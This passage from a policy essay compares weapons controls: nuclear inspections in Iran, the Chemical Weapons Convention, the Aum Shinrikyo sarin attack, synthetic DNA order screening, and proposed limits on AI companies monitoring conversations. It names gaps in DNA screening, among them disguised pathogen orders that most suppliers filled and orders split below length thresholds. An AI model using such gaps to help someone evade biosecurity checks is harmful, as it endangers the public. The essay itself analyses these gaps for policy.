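In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and inspectors lost track of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, more than ten significant quantities. Five months later, the IAEA (2025) had inspectors back at many undamaged sites but was still asking for access to the bombed sites and the uranium. Inspectors cannot reliably meet a one-month goal when a government can keep them out.

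### Inspecting chemical plants

Chemical weapons are harder to control because many of their ingredients have ordinary uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the weapons and sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, with the strictest limits on those that have few peaceful uses. Companies report their production to their governments, and international inspectors visit some of the plants. A plant making chemicals that industry uses in bulk must report production above 30 tonnes a year and is open to routine inspection above 200 tonnes.

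Those thresholds are meant to catch a state building an arsenal, so a terrorist who needs a few kilograms could stay far below them. The inspections have also missed state weapons. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators found that its government used sarin, a nerve agent, in a 2017 attack that killed more than 80 people. A member state can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

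Anderljung and Hazell note that the export controls connected with the Chemical Weapons Convention focus on chemicals and their ingredients, and do much less to restrict knowledge of how toxic the chemicals are or how to make them. A student may read about nerve agents freely but would have trouble buying the ingredients. AI companies restrict the knowledge, partly because it is the only part of a weapons project they control.

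### Aum Shinrikyo and the police

On March 20, 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo punctured bags of sarin on five Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The attack would probably have killed many more people if the sarin had been purer and the cult had spread it more effectively.

The police had plenty of warning. In 1989 Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer helping families fight the cult, vanished with his wife and baby son, and relatives found an Aum badge in their flat. In June 1994 sarin killed seven people in Matsumoto, and another victim died years later. Suspicion fell on Yoshiyuki Kono, a resident who had reported the attack and whose wife lay in a coma. That summer, people living near the cult's compound complained of fumes. By the end of the year police scientists had found traces of sarin production in the soil there, and a newspaper reported the finding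 on New Year's Day. The police finally planned a raid for March 22, but the cult expected one and attacked first.

Respect for religious freedom is a common explanation for why the police held back, and it is probably partly right. Japan's pre-war governments had persecuted religious groups, and the post-war constitution protects them. Aum gained legal status as a religious corporation in 1989, and it was quick to sue its critics and accuse officials of persecution.

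But religious status gave nobody immunity from criminal law, and respect for religion doesn't explain why the police spent months on Kono. The evidence was also scattered among police forces in three prefectures, and the force responsible for the Sakamoto case was on bad terms with his law firm. Japan had no specific law against making sarin until a month after the subway attack, and officers needed protective suits and training from the army before they could enter the compound. Religious freedom seems to have been one of several causes of the delay, and nobody can say how much of the delay it caused.

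To act sooner, the police would have needed to treat the badge as a serious lead, compare files across prefectures, ask chemical suppliers about bulk orders from the cult's front companies, and seek a warrant once they had the soil results. None of this would have required monitoring the general public. Defenders of wider surveillance can fairly reply that Aum was large and careless, while one person getting advice from an AI model could buy much less and confide in nobody. The case therefore shows only that ordinary police work can stop some mass killers.

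Aum wanted biological weapons too. According to Popular Science's *It's easier than ever to make DNA from scratch*, the virologist Seiichi Endo joined in 1987, and the cult tried to obtain the Ebola virus, apparently without success. Kevin Esvelt, a biotechnologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, finds it hard to imagine that someone with Endo's training could not assemble an influenza virus today. Such a person could now order synthetic DNA from a company.

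### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

DNA synthesis companies make DNA to order and ship it to laboratories. In 2002, when researchers first assembled an infectious virus from synthetic DNA, the DNA cost more than $10 per nucleotide, or genetic "letter". According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, the price has since fallen more than a thousandfold.

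A supplier of synthetic nucleic acids screens an order by comparing it with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, then checking who the customer is and whether they have a plausible use for it. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that suppliers are in the best position to stop a malicious buyer, because they decide whether to fill the order. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) lists about 1,000 suppliers in 81 countries, of which only 69 are known to screen and 16 are known not to. However, five firms earn 45 to 50 per cent of the world's gene synthesis revenue, and all five belong to an industry consortium whose members promise to screen.

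Tests of these checks have had worrying results. In 2006 a journalist from *The Guardian* had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address. In 2024 Esvelt and two colleagues ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 were willing to supply them, as *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* recounts. Twelve of the 36 belonged to the consortium, which replied that the test was misleading because the companies knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories. It also said its members had screened both the customer and the sequences correctly.

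That reply is reasonable, since the result is weak evidence of how companies would treat a stranger, but it is less reassuring about a malicious employee of a trusted laboratory. Strangers have succeeded too. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* describes ordering a short fragment of the Ebola genome and having it sent to a shared office without being asked any questions. A short fragment is far from a complete virus, but the order should still have prompted questions.

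On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy for federally funded life science researchers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines, which print DNA inside a laboratory, may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

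The new US rule on synthetic DNA does not cover private laboratories or individuals who receive no federal money. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Esvelt welcomed the rule but worries that an attacker could order pieces below the length limit from several companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the many benchtop machines already in use are exempt, and that scientists can alter a pathogen without buying synthetic DNA. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to suppliers' private customers. In June, scientists and former White House officials called for a general screening mandate in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

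Europe is further behind. No EU law requires suppliers to screen, although the European Commission proposed such a requirement in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. The UK government issued its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* in 2024, and ministers were considering a law in August 2026, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may start screening anyway to keep their American customers.

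RAND estimates that mandatory screening in the EU would bring average net benefits of €4.6 billion a year, compared with €1.1 billion if it applied only to EU-funded research and €193 million if it were voluntary. It also estimates that the benefits of a mandate would be six times the cost, which implies a cost of roughly €0.9 billion a year. That cost is about as large as the whole EU market because it includes research that screening would delay or drive abroad. RAND thinks its cost figures are probably too high. The benefits are much more uncertain because they depend on guesses about very rare disasters.

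Even successful screening would have gaps. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a funder that also helped pay for RAND's study. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent of providers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of companies screened and 90 per cent of those caught a dangerous order, a company chosen at random would have a 28 per cent chance of filling it. An attacker who tried five companies would have an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one that filled the order.

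If the first company to refuse an order reported it, and the resulting investigation stopped the attacker, the chance of success would stay at 28 per cent however many companies the attacker planned to try. But suppliers told RAND that they did not know whom to contact in the EU about a suspicious order. A telephone line with competent staff might be the cheapest improvement available.

### Does AI have a similar bottleneck?

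Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to plutonium because few companies can make them. O'Gara and colleagues name Nvidia, which designs the leading AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes essential equipment for the factories. Training an advanced model also requires fast connections between many chips, so inspectors could concentrate on a few large sites, as they do with enrichment plants.

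The comparison no longer holds once training ends, because a finished model, unlike plutonium, is a file that people can copy. The number of chips needed to train a dangerous model also keeps falling, while the significant quantity of plutonium stays much the same.

The companies that run the best hosted models are another bottleneck. Like large DNA suppliers, they are few and can refuse customers. But a law requiring both to screen everything they receive would intrude far more on AI users, because AI providers receive people's medical worries, business plans and complaints about their families, while DNA suppliers learn which genes a laboratory wants.

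That is a good reason to put the strictest checks on DNA orders. Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting a capability is justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and the restriction can be well targeted. DNA screening meets these conditions better than reading conversations does. Suppose it now stops half of the attackers who get past an AI company's filters. If better screening stopped 90 per cent of them, successful attacks would fall by four-fifths without anyone having to read more conversations. AI filters would still matter for attacks that don't need synthetic DNA.

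### Keeping AI monitoring to catastrophe

A legislature could limit what AI companies look for and what they do with the results. Many such limits have precedents elsewhere.

A closed list of forbidden acts is the most direct answer to function creep. The law might forbid only help with weapons that could kill thousands of people, and require a public vote to add anything else. But lists go out of date. The Soviet-developed Novichok nerve agents were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists when attackers used one against the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018. Member states added them the following year. The convention had already banned their use, because it forbids any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. An AI law could likewise name the outcome to be prevented, but officials could stretch vague wording to cover whatever they disliked.

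Automated checks can reduce the loss of privacy if they reveal nothing until a user crosses a threshold. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a check of this kind. Let α be the short sequences found in harmless organisms and common laboratory tools, β those from controlled pathogens, and β′ predicted variants of β that would still work. The software looks only for sequences in the set

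(β + β′) − α.

Cryptography can hide the rest of the order from whoever runs the check. In 2021 Apple planned something similar for photographs that users uploaded to its cloud storage. Its software would have compared them with known images of child abuse, and no employee could have seen anything until about 30 matched. Critics warned that governments would demand that Apple add other images, and Apple dropped the plan the next year.

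Both systems search for something specific, whereas people can ask about a weapon in endless ways. A classifier has to judge meaning, so it will make more mistakes. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.05 per cent of messages and a typical user sends 2,000 a year, which averages one false flag per user. If reviewers could open an account's messages only after ten flags in a year, and the errors were random, they would open about 110 innocent accounts out of a billion. But a virologist with 5 per cent of messages flagged would reach ten in about five weeks. A threshold therefore protects most people very well, but it does little for specialists unless the provider has vetted them and adjusted their limit. An attacker might also stay below the threshold, so the software should refuse from the first flag, even if no person sees the conversation until the tenth.

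A person should read the flagged messages before the company reports anyone, which answers the objection that machines lack judgement. The new American DNA policy is less cautious, since approved screening systems will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. That may be acceptable for laboratories that know about the checks, but it would be reckless for a billion chatbot users. Reviewers who see almost only false alarms may start dismissing everything, or may pass cases on to avoid blame. AI companies could test their reviewers by giving them invented cases among the real ones, as airports test staff by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags.

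A ban on using a weapons filter's data for other purposes would reassure users who fear that the filter will expose their lesser offences. Such a ban is hard to maintain when the data could solve a terrible crime. Singapore's government said it would use its Covid-19 contact-tracing system only to trace infections, but admitted in January 2021 that the police could obtain the data and had done so in a murder investigation. Parliament then passed a law allowing police access for seven categories of serious crime. A ban would be more credible if it stopped courts from using the data as evidence of any other offence, and more credible still if the company deleted all the data it did not need.

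Outside auditors could check that a company is following these rules, which would help because users cannot see what the software looks for. Iraq's secret programme is a warning against examining only what auditors are shown, so they should choose records themselves and send their own test messages to check whether the software misses attacks or flags an innocent question about, say, a strike. They also need money. The US standards agency NIST is supposed to test DNA screening systems and suppliers, but only "subject to the availability of funding".

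Expiry dates are meant to stop emergency powers from becoming permanent. Japan passed a law in 1999 that lets officials inspect the premises of groups that have committed indiscriminate mass murder. Each order lasts no more than three years, but officials have repeatedly renewed the one against Aum and its successors since 2000. Every renewal may have been justified, but renewal can become a habit. An expiry date had more effect in the United States in 2015, when the law behind the NSA's bulk collection of phone records was about to lapse. Congress, which knew about the programme from Snowden's disclosures, ended the bulk collection. For AI, the power to report users could expire while AI systems continued to refuse to help with catastrophic misuse, so that a legislative deadlock would not give attackers an opening.

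An appeals process helps people whom the system wrongly blocks. When a DNA supplier flags an order, the customer can often resolve the problem by explaining what the DNA is for. RAND assumes that this check costs €100, although some companies say they pay only $20 per customer. If 100,000 researchers a year appealed against an AI company's refusals, checks at $20 each would cost $2 million. An attacker could also appeal, using forged papers or a real job at a laboratory. The reviewer should therefore confirm who is asking and what they are working on, then give them access to the subjects they need without explaining exactly what triggered the refusal.
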